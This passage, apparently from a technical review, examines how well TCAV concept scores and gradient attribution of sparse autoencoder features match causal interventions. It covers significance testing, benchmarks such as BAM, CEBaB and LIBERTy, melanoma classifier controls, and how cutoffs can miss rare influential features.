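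In another part of the experiment, Schnoor and colleagues increased the total number of images and found that the hard vote's variance stayed flat while the smooth votes' variance fell. But they trained the hard vote's CAV on 50 images throughout and used all the images for the smooth votes. The comparison therefore can't show that hard voting itself kept the variance from falling.

They also ran a larger test on bird photographs, with ten attributes, ten classes, three random seeds and budgets of 40, 160 and 400 examples, redrawing the examples 250 times. Redrawing shows how much a score changes with different pictures, but not whether a wing colour that scores 0.5 affects the network's decision. Testing that would require recolouring the wing.

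Wenkmann and Garreau draw conclusions only about stability, noting that it is hard to compare the accuracy of methods without a ground truth. Schnoor and colleagues state that their score doesn't establish a causal effect. Even a perfect estimate of $\mu$ would only give the sensitivity along the average CAV, including whatever fabric or background that CAV contains.

Training one CAV on all the examples is the better starting point for someone worried about missing an effect, because splitting the examples weakens every real signal. The user can then retrain the CAV on redrawn sets of the same size as the original to measure how much the results vary by chance, and report each photograph's sensitivity with an interval. If an interval includes both zero and a large effect, there were too few examples to tell which is right.

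### What a significance test misses

A significance test can detect a weak effect that a cutoff on the score would reject. In the example with $\mu/\sigma = 0.04$, runs of 20 examples average 0.571, so a cutoff of 0.6 rejects the effect no matter how many runs are added. If every run uses new examples, a t-test against 0.5 would detect the difference about 89% of the time with the 500 runs that Kim and colleagues typically use, but only about 10% of the time with 30 runs.

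However, more runs can't reveal a concept's influence if its true score is 0.5, as when yellow supports "taxi" in half of the photographs and opposes it in the rest. A test at the 5% level will reject 0.5 in about 5% of analyses, the same rate as for an irrelevant concept. Comparing the scores with those of random CAVs doesn't help either, because random CAVs also average 0.5. The user would have to test something else, such as whether the average magnitude of the sensitivities is larger than for random CAVs.

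All-or-nothing scores make a test weak in a different way. Suppose each of 20 stripes CAVs scores either 0 or 1, as happens when only a weighted sum remains above the layer. Fifteen score 1, so the average is 0.75. Of 20 random CAVs, ten score 1, so their average is 0.5. Welch's t-test, which Nicolson and colleagues use for this comparison, gives

$$t = \frac{0.75 - 0.50}{\sqrt{0.197/20 + 0.263/20}} \approx 1.65,$$

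where 0.197 and 0.263 are the sample variances of the two groups. Significance at the 5% level requires a $t$ of about 2.03, so the stripes fail. The 95% interval for the difference runs from about −0.06 to 0.56. It includes zero, but it also includes a very large difference, and "not significant" conceals this.

With the same 20 scores, the test against a fixed 0.5 gives $t \approx 2.52$, which is above the 2.09 needed for significance, so the stripes now pass. This test is more sensitive because it ignores the noise in the random CAVs. A reader who learns only that stripes "were not significant" can't tell whether the other common version of the test would have found them significant.

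One can calculate in advance how often such a test will miss. Suppose that stripes CAVs really score 1 with probability 0.75 and random CAVs with probability 0.5. Twenty runs of each detect the difference in only about 37% of analyses. The number of runs needed for an 80% chance depends on the significance level:

| Significance level | Runs of each kind for an 80% chance of detection |
|---|---|
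| 5% | about 55 |
| 1%, as Nicolson and colleagues use | about 80 |
| 0.05%, a 5% level corrected for 100 concepts | about 130 |

Testing more concepts therefore makes each concept's effect harder to detect, unless the number of runs per concept also increases. An audit that tests hundreds of concepts with 20 or 30 runs each will miss many moderate effects, so a concept's absence from the list of significant results is weak evidence that the network ignores it.

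Using too few runs also exaggerates the effects that reach significance. With 20 runs of each kind, a concept usually needs an observed difference of at least 0.30 to be significant. If the true difference is 0.25, most analyses that find a significant difference will overestimate it.

### When the test itself is too lenient

These calculations assume that the runs are independent and that the test has the right error rate. But Pfau and colleagues found that TCAV's t-test had a false positive rate of 100% on the concepts they considered. They explain that scores from meaningless vectors are not normally distributed and that the t-test underestimates how much those scores vary.

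Reusing the concept set can make a meaningless concept look significant. Suppose someone uses 50 random pictures as the "concept" and trains 500 CAVs, each with a different reference set. Because all the CAVs share those 50 pictures, their scores may cluster around 0.6 with a standard deviation of 0.1. A t-test against 0.5 then gives a value of about 22. Another 50 random pictures might have given scores around 0.4 and an equally significant result in the opposite direction. More runs with the same 50 pictures only make the false positive look more certain.

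Pfau and colleagues replace the t-test with a permutation test, which shuffles the labels "concept" and "reference" among the example pictures, recomputes the vector and its effect, and counts how often the shuffled labels produce an effect as large as the real ones do. Its false positive rate was 0% on the same concepts. That is a clear improvement, but the rate doesn't measure how often the test misses real effects, since a test that rejected every concept would also have a rate of 0%.

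The permutation test can hide a strong effect if it uses too few permutations. With 500, the smallest possible p-value under the usual counting rule is 1/501, just under 0.002. A Bonferroni correction for 25 tests at the 5% level sets the threshold at 0.002, so a concept that beats every shuffled version barely passes. With 26 tests, the threshold falls below 1/501, and no concept can pass, however large its effect. Pfau and colleagues warn that the number of permutations must therefore grow in proportion to the number of layers, and they tested only some layers to keep the running time down.

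## How do TCAV scores compare with changing the concept itself?

A better statistical test can show that a score isn't due to chance, but not that stripes affect the network's output. Testing that requires editing the stripes in the photograph, or removing the part of the activations that lies along the CAV, and running the network again. These two interventions measure different things, and both can give misleading results.

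### Editing the input

Goyal, Feder and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)*, define a concept's effect as the average change in the output when someone switches the concept on and leaves everything else as it was:

$$\mathrm{CaCE}(C, f) = \mathbb{E}\big[f(x) \mid do(C = 1)\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[f(x) \mid do(C = 0)\big].$$

Here $f(x)$ is the network's output for picture $x$, usually a probability, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over pictures. The notation $do(C = 1)$ means that someone makes the concept present, whatever else the picture shows. Been Kim, the first author of the TCAV paper, also co-wrote this paper.

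The $do$ matters because concepts occur together. Suppose that 90% of street photographs with cars also contain a bicycle, but only 10% of those without cars do. A network outputs 1 for "bicycle" if a photograph contains a bicycle and 0 otherwise, regardless of cars. Its average output is 0.9 for photographs with cars and 0.1 for those without, a difference of 0.8. But editing the cars out doesn't change any output, so the causal concept effect of cars is 0.

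The definition assumes that someone can change one concept alone, which is impossible when concepts exclude each other, since switching on "night" also switches off "day". The effect is a signed average, so, like the TCAV score, it cancels out for a concept that helps in half of the pictures and hurts in the rest. Measuring the effect on each picture separately avoids this cancellation.

Few photographs can be edited exactly, so Goyal and colleagues trained a generative model, a conditional variational autoencoder, to make pictures from a class label, a concept label and some random numbers. They either generated two new pictures from the same random numbers, one with the concept and one without, or encoded a real picture and regenerated it with the concept switched. The model learns from the same biased data as the network, so it may add a car when the requested concept is a bicycle.

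Regenerating the pictures can also hide an effect. For one network trained on coloured bars, exact recolouring changed the output by 0.39. The pairs of new pictures showed a change of 0.44, but the regenerated pictures showed only 0.04. An audit based on the regenerated pictures would have missed almost all of the network's reliance on colour.

Goyal and colleagues suggest two checks on a generator. The effect should be large when the "concept" is the class itself, and close to zero when it is a random marker unrelated to the class. On coloured digits, the first check gave 0.152 out of a maximum of 0.2, and the second gave 0.003. Failing these checks is a good reason to distrust the generator's other estimates, though passing doesn't prove they are right.

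### Removing the concept from the activations

The second intervention needs no new picture. With a unit CAV $v$, the product $a \cdot v$ is how far the activations $a$ extend along the concept's direction, and

$$a' = a - (a \cdot v)\,v$$

removes that component. Running the rest of the network on $a'$ gives the estimated effect, $h(a) - h(a')$.

If only a weighted sum with weights $w$ remains above the layer, this works out as

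$$h(a) - h(a') = (a \cdot v)(w \cdot v) = (a \cdot v)\,S,$$

the conceptual sensitivity multiplied by the amount of the concept in the picture. At other layers, removal is a finite step back along the CAV, so it can reveal a saturated effect that the gradient misses. But it uses the same CAV as TCAV. If that CAV points partly towards fabric, both methods will be wrong in related ways, whereas an edited photograph doesn't depend on a CAV at all.

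Removing a concept can also damage other information. For example, the earlier layer has activations $(s+n,\ n)$, where $s$ is the amount of stripes and $n$ is the brightness of the background, and the logit is $a_1 + 2a_2$. A picture with $s = 1$ and $n = 4$ has activations $(5, 4)$ and a logit of 13.

| Intervention | Activations afterwards | Logit | Apparent effect of stripes |
|---|---|---|---|
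| Edit the stripes out of the picture | (4, 4) | 12 | +1 |
| Remove the component along the pattern (1, 0) | (0, 4) | 8 | +5 |
| Remove the component along the filter (0.71, −0.71) | (4.5, 4.5) | 13.5 | −0.5 |

With the pattern, $a \cdot v$ measures $s + n$, so removal deletes brightness too. The filter measures the stripes correctly but subtracts them in the wrong direction. The remedy is to measure with the filter and subtract along the pattern:

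$$a' = a - (w_f \cdot a)\,p, \qquad w_f = (1, -1), \quad p = (1, 0),$$

which gives $(4, 4)$, the same as the edit. LEACE, a formula for erasing a concept from activations, combines the two in essentially this way, except that it sets the concept to its average level instead of zero.

Zero along the CAV often doesn't mean the concept is absent. If striped pictures average 5 along the CAV and plain ones average 3, removing the whole component from a striped picture shifts it by 5 on average, but only 2 of that corresponds to stripes. Some concepts have no absent state. *LIBERTy* (Toker, Calderon and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for explanations of text classifiers, used LEACE to erase only medical symptoms. A patient can have no fever, but erasing someone's gender or occupation doesn't correspond to any real change.

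A concept may also be readable from more than one direction. Iterative nullspace projection (INLP) therefore trains a linear classifier, removes its direction, trains another on what is left, and repeats. In *CEBaB*, which used ten rounds, linear classifiers did no better than chance after four or five. Removing each extra direction adds to the risk of deleting something else that the network uses.

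### TCAV against exact edits

Goyal and colleagues compared TCAV with edits they could make exactly. In one collection the class was the orientation of a bar and the concept was its colour. In the other they pasted an object onto photographs of bathrooms and showers, always at the same size and place. They trained a network for each of several degrees of association between the concept and the class:

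| Pictures | Share with the concept in each class | Effect of exact edits | TCAV score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bars | 60% and 40% | 0.00 | 0.76 |
| Bars | 99% and 50% | 0.39 | 0.96 |
| Bars | 98% and 2% | 0.47 | 0.96 |
| Bars | 99% and 1% | 0.58 | 1.00 |
| Rooms | 60% and 40% | 0.13 | 0.72 |
| Rooms | 99% and 50% | 0.33 | 0.94 |
| Rooms | 95% and 5% | 0.60 | 0.99 |
| Rooms | 99% and 1% | 0.69 | 1.00 |

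The first row is a false alarm, and so is a further example in which 90% of the horizontal bars and 10% of the vertical ones were red. The network learned to ignore colour, yet colour scored 1.0. Goyal and colleagues think the correlation between colour and class caused the high score. This probably happened because most red example pictures also showed horizontal bars, so the CAV for red pointed partly towards "horizontal". Using equal numbers of horizontal and vertical bars in the example pictures would avoid that.

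The comparison slightly understates how well TCAV does, because Goyal and colleagues read the score as an amount of importance that starts at 0. The neutral value is 0.5, so a score of 0.76 for an irrelevant colour is too high by 0.26. Within each collection, the TCAV scores also rank the networks in the table correctly, apart from one tie. But the additional bars network, which ignored colour, scored as high as the one with an effect of 0.58, and networks with effects of 0.33 and 0.69 received nearly the same score.

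Every concept in the table with an effect of 0.33 or more had a TCAV score of at least 0.94, so there were no misses. That is mildly reassuring, but each network had a single planted concept associated with one class, which is about the easiest kind of influence to detect.

### Pasted objects and scenes

*Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance* introduced BAM, a set of 100,000 images that combine ten kinds of object with ten kinds of scene. One network learned to name the object and another to name the scene. Removing the objects confirmed that the networks relied on different things. The scene network's accuracy went from 94.0% to 95.5%, while the object network's fell to 9.7%, no better than guessing among ten classes.

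The benchmark scores a method by how much more importance it gives to objects in the object network than in the scene network. TCAV had the largest difference of the methods tested. Grad-CAM, a saliency method that uses the last convolutional layer, was a close second.

A second test used ten networks trained to classify scenes. The first was trained with a dog in every picture of one scene class, the second with a dog in every picture of two classes, and so on up to all ten. The more classes share the dog, the less it helps a network identify any one of them. The "bamboo forest" class had the dog in all ten networks. Removing the dog lowered accuracy on that class by 14 to 21 percentage points when up to six classes shared it, and by at most 2 points when seven or more did. TCAV's scores followed this pattern more closely than those of any saliency method.

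However, almost all of the drop comes between the sixth and seventh networks, so TCAV mainly had to separate the first six networks from the last four to get a high correlation. TCAV also had almost ideal examples, 100 scenes with a pasted dog and 100 without, from the same collection as the test pictures. The final score averaged only the layers that passed a significance test, whereas Schrouff and colleagues found no difference for backpacks or bedrooms at the last layer alone.

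BAM is explicitly designed to test for false alarms. It also provides a little evidence about misses, because TCAV could not have distinguished the two networks if it had given objects low scores in the network whose predictions depended on them.

### Melanoma classifiers with known targets

Rahman and colleagues used a harder test, with concepts that nobody can paste into a picture. Dermatologists use a 7-point checklist to judge whether a skin lesion is a melanoma. It covers pigment network, blue-whitish veil, vascular structures, pigmentation, streaks, dots and globules, and regression structures (areas where the lesion has faded).

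The researchers trained a diffusion model, which turns random noise into a picture step by step, to take seven input numbers called knobs, one for each sign. To measure a sign's effect on a classifier, they turned its knob from 0 to 1 while keeping the noise, the intended overall colour and the other six knobs fixed, and recorded how much the classifier's logit changed. They repeated this from four starting points, called bases, each with different settings for the other knobs.

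A separate network, trained on experts' labels, was used to test whether the knobs worked. For four of the seven signs, the matching knob increased the sign more than any other knob did: pigment network, vascular structures, pigmentation and regression structures.

Rahman and colleagues next made positive controls, which are classifiers trained to detect one sign, but the first of these, for veil, was badly made. They trained it on the top and bottom quarters of the training pictures, ranked by an automatic veil score. Almost no pictures had a veil (only 41 of 33,126 scored 0.5 or more), so the two groups barely differed in veil (0.33 standard deviations) and differed much more in vascular structures (1.22). The generated edits showed that the classifier responded to vascular structures and pigmentation. This was probably correct, but the audit failed by its own rule. TCAV passed because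 its concept pictures had been chosen with the same automatic score, and so shared the control's error.

For the second attempt, they paired each picture that scored high on the target sign with one that scored low on it, had the same diagnosis and was similar on the other six signs. The two pictures in each pair differed by at least 2.14 standard deviations on the target sign and by at most 0.158 on any other sign. They used three ResNet-50 controls and one Vision Transformer (ViT) for each of the four signs, 16 in all.

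They then tested four methods on these controls: the generated edits, their own version of TCAV, Captum's version with default settings, and a linear regression that predicted a classifier's logit on real photographs from scores for the seven signs and the average colour.

| Method | What a control had to show | Passed |
|---|---|---|
| Generated edits | target has the largest positive, significant effect in 3 of 4 bases | 16 of 16 |
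| TCAV, Rahman and colleagues' version | target has the highest average score, significantly different from random CAVs, in 6 of 8 settings | 11 of 16 |
| TCAV, Captum | the same in 3 of 4 settings | 0 of 3 |
| Linear regression | target has the largest coefficient | 16 of 16 |

The eight TCAV settings combined two layers, two ways of choosing concept pictures, and melanomas or benign lesions as the test pictures.

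They also checked whether each method gave similar results for similar classifiers. A profile lists a method's results for one classifier across all the signs. A rank correlation of 1 between two profiles means that the signs fall in the same order in both.

| Method | Same architecture, different random seed | Different classifiers |
|---|---|---|
| Generated edits | 0.883 | 0.717 |
| TCAV, Rahman and colleagues' version | 0.318 | 0.072 |
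| TCAV, Captum | 0.209 | 0.252 |
| Linear regression | 0.976 | 0.647 |

The edits and the regression both found that two classifiers trained from different seeds were much alike. Most of the disagreement between their TCAV profiles therefore probably comes from TCAV rather than from real differences in the signs they rely on. A method can also give stable results that are inaccurate, as the regression's results for real melanoma classifiers show below.

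### Why did TCAV fail five controls?

Rahman and colleagues attribute TCAV's weak results partly to layers where scores are nearly all exactly 0 or 1. This explains Captum's results well, since they ran it only on the last of their two layers, where 95.8% of its scores were 0 or 1. When several signs score 1 in every run, they tie for first place, and the researchers broke such ties by the order the signs were listed in. The result of 0 out of 3 is a good reason to be cautious about TCAV scores from that layer, but it is weak evidence about TCAV elsewhere.

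The all-or-nothing layer doesn't explain why only 11 of the 16 controls passed. It was one of the two layers tested in the ResNet-50 controls, and 11 of those 12 controls passed. The five failures were one ResNet-50 trained on pigmentation and all four Vision Transformers, which have a nonlinear step between the last block and the logit. If five failures had fallen at random among the 16 controls, they would have included all four transformers only about 0.3% of the time.

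The transformers may have failed because this version of TCAV averages activations over all the tokens before training the CAV. The last block of a standard ViT-B/16 produces 197 vectors for an image, one for each of 196 patches and one for the class token. The model computes the logit from the class token alone. At that block, the CAV that Rahman and colleagues trained therefore describes mainly patch vectors that can no longer affect the output, while the gradient involves only the class token. Four of the eight settings used the last block, and a control was allowed to fail at most two, so unreliable scores there would be enough to fail every transformer. Training the CAV on the class token would test this explanation.

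A control passed only if its target ranked first, so it could fail even when the target's score was high and significant, if another sign scored slightly higher. The five failures therefore don't necessarily show that TCAV gave low scores to influential concepts, but they are still errors for someone who wants to know which sign matters most.

### How far to trust the edits

The perfect result for the generated edits has weaknesses too. The knobs did a poor job of isolating single concepts. Turning up pigmentation raised the measured veil by 7.2 standard deviations but pigmentation itself by only 3.2. The rule also depends only on which knob ranks first, so it doesn't test whether the other effects are right, and several of those were large and negative.

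The same automatic labels were also used to train the generator and define the controls, so an error in those labels could have produced a pass. Rahman and colleagues therefore made 12 more controls for three of the signs, using labels from the separately trained network. Regression structures had too few matching pairs to test. All 12 controls passed, but the team didn't run TCAV on them.

They also trained 18 classifiers on shuffled melanoma labels. Four of these would have passed as pigmentation controls, since turning the pigmentation knob slightly changes almost any network's output. A stricter measure divides the gap between the target's effect and the next largest effect by the classifier's usual spread. This measure separated the real controls from all 18 shuffled-label classifiers for pigment network and vascular structures, and did the same for seven of the eight pigmentation controls.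 For regression structures, the gap was close to zero. The evidence for the edits is therefore strong for pigment network and vascular structures, good for pigmentation, and weak for regression structures.

The linear regression's score of 16 out of 16 is the least informative result in the table, because the regression's main weakness is that it can't separate signs that occur together, and matching the pictures removed most of that overlap.

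The two methods with perfect records, concept edits and linear regression, gave conflicting results on six real melanoma classifiers. The edits had average effects of +2.77 logits for pigmentation, +2.17 for regression structures and only +0.29 for vascular structures. In all six classifiers, the linear regression ranked vascular structures first and gave regression structures a negative coefficient.

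Part of the disagreement arose because the vascular knob also lowered other signs, which partly hid the influence of the vascular change. When Rahman and colleagues divided the knob's effect among the changes they could measure in the pictures, the vascular change contributed between +0.40 and +1.25 logits, and the falls in other signs contributed between −0.12 and −0.77. This analysis explained at most 29% of the variation in the logits, so it is suggestive at best, and the opposite results for regression structures remain unexplained.

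### Edits that people wrote

Text is easier to edit than images of skin. *CEBaB* starts from 2,299 restaurant reviews, which crowdworkers rewrote to change only the opinion on one aspect, either food, service, noise or ambiance. For example, a worker might change praise for the lobster to a complaint and leave the remarks about the decor and the waiter alone. Each opinion could be positive, negative or unknown, meaning the review didn't mention that aspect. The resulting dataset has 15,089 texts. For 99% of the edits, at least three of five other workers agreed that the opinion had changed as intended.

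The networks predicted a review's star rating. The effect of an edit is the difference between two lists of probabilities, one for each number of stars:

$$\text{effect} = f(\text{edited review}) - f(\text{original review}).$$

Each explanation method had to predict this list. For TCAV, the prediction was the list of tanh-scaled sensitivities, one for each star rating. These are the errors for BERT, a language model, with five star ratings. Lower is better everywhere:

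| Method | Direction | Size | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar real review | 0.61 | 0.44 | 0.81 |
| Regression on the opinions (S-Learner) | 0.63 | 0.54 | 0.74 |
| Difference between group averages | 0.72 | 0.62 | 0.82 |
| Removal by INLP | 0.59 | 0.73 | 0.80 |
| Network retrained without the concept (CausaLM) | 0.78 | 0.68 | 0.86 |
| TCAV | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.82 |
| ConceptSHAP | 1.11 | 0.56 | 1.25 |
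| Random guess | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.94 |

The direction error is one minus the cosine similarity, so 1 means no relation to the real effect. The size error compares the lengths of the predicted and real lists, and the last column is the distance between the two lists. The "similar real review" method, a simple baseline, finds another review whose predicted opinions match those of the edited text and compares the network's outputs. ConceptSHAP divides credit among several CAVs by trying them in every combination.

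TCAV's direction error was between 0.99 and 1.02 for all four networks tested, with two, three or five rating classes. The way TCAV was adapted to the test almost guaranteed this poor result. The CAV for food separated reviews that mention the food from reviews that don't, regardless of whether they praised or criticized it. TCAV also received no information about which change the worker had made, so it gave the same prediction for a change from positive to negative as for a change from positive to unknown.

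INLP wasn't given the change either, yet it had one of the lowest direction errors for BERT. This is probably because the effect of removing a concept depends on what the review contains. Removing the opinion lowers the rating of a favourable review and raises that of a hostile one. A gradient along "talks about food" isn't measured relative to what the review already says about the food. For GPT-2, however, INLP's direction error was also 1.00.

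The other two columns suggest that TCAV's predictions were close to zero. For BERT, the distance between the two lists is 0.82 and the difference in their lengths is 0.78. When two lists are unrelated in direction, these figures can be this close only if one list is very short. TCAV would then have understated nearly every effect, possibly because of a mismatch in units. A unit step along a CAV may be tiny compared with the change caused by rewriting a review, and the adaptation did not correct for that. Near-zero predictions would also explain why TCAV did fairly well when there were only two classes, because most edits then hardly change the output and predicting no change is a good guess.

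*CEBaB* is therefore good evidence that raw sensitivities don't predict the effects of edits, but poor evidence about what a TCAV score would miss with a CAV for "good food". The measured effects of edits are also an inexact reference, because when two workers edited the same review towards the same goal, the star ratings could differ, though usually by no more than one star.

### Edits that carry their consequences

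Toker and colleagues built LIBERTy as a successor because they doubt that rewriting a text by hand gives the right reference. In the real world, changing one thing changes others. Suppose a network predicts a nurse's risk of violence at work, and gender influences which department a nurse works in. If changing only the stated gender raises the predicted risk by 0.1, and the resulting change of department adds 0.3, the effect of gender is 0.1 with the department held fixed, or 0.4 with the department change included.

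LIBERTy uses the second definition. Each text comes from an explicit causal model, a set of formulas that define how every concept depends on others and on chance. To edit a text, LIBERTy sets one concept, recomputes whatever depends on it, keeps the chance factors fixed, and has the language model GPT-4o write the text again from the same outline and character details. The three collections are interviews with nurses, patients' descriptions of symptoms, and job applicants' statements.

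The generated texts didn't always express the intended concept values. Human checkers found 97.9% of them in the nurses' interviews and 100% in the patients' texts, but only 84.7% in the applicants' statements. If a text doesn't express a changed value, the measured effect will be too small.

One of the measures is the share of concept pairs that a method puts in the right order of importance, for which guessing would give about 0.5:

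| Method | Nurses | Patients | Applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching with similar texts | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.78 |
| Edits written by a language model | 0.77 | 0.48 | 0.60 |
| Removal by LEACE | not tested | 0.62 | not tested |
| ConceptSHAP with TCAV's vectors | 0.44 | 0.33 | 0.45 |

The last two rows cover three fine-tuned networks, and the first two also include Llama-3.1 and GPT-4o. ConceptSHAP did no better than guessing, and it did worse than guessing on the patients' texts. But ConceptSHAP uses only TCAV's CAVs, not its gradients or sign counts, so the result casts doubt on those CAVs, or on how ConceptSHAP uses them, rather than on TCAV scores.

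Edits written by a language model did better than matching on *CEBaB* but worse on LIBERTy. Toker and colleagues think language models did well on *CEBaB* because they edit as people do, changing as few words as possible. A method can therefore look accurate because it imitates the human edits it is scored against.

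## Do gradient scores also miss influential features in language models?

LIBERTy, *CEBaB* and TCAV all start from concepts that people have already named. If nobody thinks to test neckties, TCAV can't reveal that a network reacts to them. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) object that such methods make researchers "begin with the answer". They instead train a second network to find features in a language model's activations, then look for the features that matter. Testing each of the tens of thousands of candidates by intervention is slow, so they rank them with gradients.

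### Features without names

The second network is a sparse autoencoder (SAE). It approximates a layer's activations $a$ as a sum of a few directions from a long list:

$$a = \sum_i z_i d_i + b + \text{error}.$$

Here $d_i$ is the unit-length direction of feature $i$, and $b$ is a constant vector. The number $z_i$ is the feature's strength, which most papers call its activation. Training minimises the error plus a penalty on large strengths, so nearly all strengths are zero for any given word. After training, people find out what a feature stands for by looking at the texts in which it is active.

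Marks and colleagues trained SAEs on Pythia-70M, a small language model, with 64 features for every activation in the layer. The SAEs' reconstruction error contained 1–15% of the variance in the activations. Influence that passes through this error isn't attributed to any feature, so they score the error as a separate component.

A feature's direction can replace a CAV. *Bias Analysis of L2 Speaking Assessment Systems Using Concept Activation Vectors* (2026) combines SAE features with CAVs by training the concept classifier on SAE feature strengths instead of raw activations. It then maps the resulting direction back into activation space and computes gradient-based sensitivity as for an ordinary CAV.

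### Sensitivity times strength

Switching a feature off is like removing a CAV's component from the activations. For a small change, the output falls by about

$$h(a) - h(a - z d) \approx z\,\big(\nabla h(a) \cdot d\big) = z S,$$

where $S$ is the conceptual sensitivity with $d$ as the CAV. If a feature has strength 2 and $S$ is 1.5, switching it off should lower the logit by about 3. This product is the usual gradient attribution of an SAE feature. When researchers compare two inputs, they replace $z$ with the difference in strength between them, and the method is called attribution patching.

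An SAE uses one set of weights to measure a feature and another to write it back. It can therefore measure the feature with a filter and subtract it along a pattern, which is the remedy in the example with stripes and background brightness.

Because attribution multiplies by $z$, a feature that is off gets an attribution of zero, even if switching it on would change the output a lot. TCAV would still count the sign of $S$ for that feature. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026), the SAEs for a 26-layer Gemma model had 425,984 features in total, but only 10,700 to 31,100 of them (2.5% to 7.3%) got a nonzero score for any one example. The zeros are correct as a measure of what produced the output, but they miss features that could change it.

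### What the 2024 work found

Intervening on every component of a language model is often impossible because each intervention needs its own run. For a prompt of 1,024 tokens (words or pieces of words), Chinchilla 70B has 2.7 billion combinations of neuron and position. Attribution patching scores them all with two forward passes and one backward pass. *AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) compared this method with exact interventions in Pythia models of up to 12 billion parameters and found two kinds of false negative.

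Gradient scores can miss influential components when attention weights are saturated close to 0 or 1. Kramár and colleagues recompute these weights exactly and use the gradient only for the rest of the network. On a prompt about cities and countries, this method recovered most of the attention components that the plain gradient had missed.

The other comes from effects that nearly cancel. Suppose a component raises the output by 1.0 directly and lowers it by 0.9 through later layers, so its total effect is 0.1. If the gradient overstates the second effect by 10%, the estimate is $1.0 - 0.99 = 0.01$, a tenth of the true effect. To break up the cancellation, Kramár and colleagues block the gradient through one layer at a time and average the absolute values of the resulting estimates. Among the neuron misses this corrected in Pythia-12B, two of the three worst had direct effects about 5 and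 12 times their total effects. The problem was less serious over many prompts, because a component's effects rarely cancel in the same way on all of them.

Both gradient problems harm TCAV less often than they harm attribution patching, because TCAV goes wrong only if the slope is exactly zero or has the wrong sign. In the cancellation example, the sign is wrong only if the error in the second path is more than 11%. At 12%, the estimate is $1.0 - 1.008 = -0.008$, so the component seems to reduce the output.

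Kramár and colleagues worried more about missing influential components than about false alarms, because anyone can check the top-ranked components with exact interventions, while finding a missed component could require testing all the others. They therefore intervened on random groups of the remaining components to estimate an upper limit on the largest effect they had missed, a kind of check that TCAV lacks.

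### How well gradients predict interventions

Later measurements suggest that gradients work better for single SAE features than for larger components. *When Attribution Patching Lies* describes an attention head in GPT-2 that ranked 7th by its true effect but 27th by the gradient, which understated the effect by a factor of 4.4. For about 2,500 SAE features at each of two layers of the same model, gradient estimates and exact effects correlated above 0.999. Changing one feature is probably a much smaller step than replacing a whole head's output. Marks and colleagues also found the estimates accurate for most features, but too low in the earliest layers, where more of the network lies between the feature and the output. They corrected this with ten-step integrated gradients.

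Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, tested a different way of finding features. Many researchers choose features whose strength rises and falls with the behaviour they are studying, and then intervene on them. Guo and colleagues tested whether such associations predict the interventions' effects. They used four language models, each with an SAE at one layer, and eleven tasks such as naming capitals and adding numbers. They selected features on 7,063 prompts and measured effects on another 1,755.

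One prompt was "In Turkey, people commonly speak", which Gemma-2-9B completed with "Turkish" with a probability of 0.349. Switching off the feature that ranked first by association hardly changed this. Switching off the feature that ranked 23rd raised it to 0.403, although that edit was only a quarter of the size. Guo and colleagues chose this example after seeing the overall results, which were similar:

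| Model | Gradient predicts the right sign | Probe predicts the right sign | Gradient effect as a share of the probe's |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 92% | 21% | 4.6% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 91% | 22% | 3.2% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 93% | 17% | 2.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 97% | 35% | 3.2% |

The probe is a linear regression of the model's output on a feature's score at the last token. The sign columns cover only removals that changed the output. The last column gives medians for small steps along a feature's direction. The gradient matched the measured effect of these steps almost exactly, so the probe typically overstated the effect by a factor of 20 to 35.

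The probe's sign predictions look worse than chance because Guo and colleagues count a prediction of zero as wrong. Many features are active only at earlier tokens, which the probe doesn't read. In three of the four models, about a third of the selected features had a noticeable effect according to the gradient but almost none according to the probe. The probe missed these features because it relies on association, while the gradient detected them.

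A probe can give a misleading result even when it reads the right place. In an example from Guo and colleagues, two activations are always equal, but the output copies only the second. A probe on the first gives a slope of 1, even though changing the first alone doesn't change the output. No amount of ordinary data could reveal this, because the two activations never differ in it.

The sign results come closest to testing what TCAV counts. If a feature is active at a single token, its strength is positive, so its attribution has the same sign as $S$. An error rate of 3% to 9% could move a TCAV score by at most 0.09. That is reassuring about using gradients, though a CAV from a small concept set may behave differently from an SAE direction. Accuracy also depends on the step size. When Guo and colleagues pushed each feature as far as its largest observed strength, gradients still gave the right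 sign for nearly all of them. At five times that distance, most predictions were off by more than half.

*Causal Dimensionality of Transformer Representations* (Sarkar and Deka, 2026) reports weaker agreement. For 1,000 random features in Gemma-2-2B, the rank correlation between gradient scores and exact patching was 0.84, and it was above 0.95 among the top 5%. The correlation between gradient scores and the effects of switching features off was only 0.36. That figure is imprecise, since its p-value of 0.01 implies a sample of about 50 features, but the product $zS$ should predict the effect of switching a feature off. A high correlation with one kind of intervention therefore doesn't guarantee accuracy for another.

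### How a cutoff on averages drops a rare feature

A perfect gradient doesn't prevent misses if a cutoff follows it. Researchers usually average each feature's attributions over many inputs and keep the features above some value. Take two features and a cutoff of 0.05:

| Active on | Effect when active | Average effect | Kept? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% of inputs | 4 logits | 0.04 | no |
| all inputs | 0.1 logits | 0.10 | yes |

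The cutoff drops a feature that could decide the answer whenever it appears, and keeps one that may never change an answer. Exact interventions would give the same averages and therefore the same result. Kramár and colleagues saw this in a few components that responded only to one name, and they note that their reference measure would rate such components as unimportant. Reporting how often a feature is active, and its average effect when it is, would reveal the rare one. That average would be noisy, though, because the rare feature would be active in only about ten of 1,000 inputs.

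TCAV doesn't average effects, so this miss doesn't directly apply to it. If the logit is a weighted sum of the two features, both have a positive $S$ on every input, even where the rare feature is off, and both score 1. But if the rare feature's $S$ is positive on 1% of inputs and exactly zero elsewhere, its TCAV score is 0.01, which readers would take as strong opposition.

Rare features also create a trap for anyone who multiplies averages. Guo and colleagues use the identity

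$$\operatorname{mean}(zS) = \operatorname{mean}(z)\operatorname{mean}(S) + \operatorname{cov}(z, S).$$

Suppose the rare feature has $z = 4$ and $S = 1$ on 1% of inputs, and both are zero elsewhere. Its average effect is 0.04, but the product of the averages is $0.04 \times 0.01 = 0.0004$, which is a hundred times too small. The difference is the covariance between $z$ and $S$. This covariance was larger than the product for a substantial share of the features that Guo and colleagues selected. A TCAV user who multiplied a class's average sensitivity by the average amount of the concept would make the same mistake.

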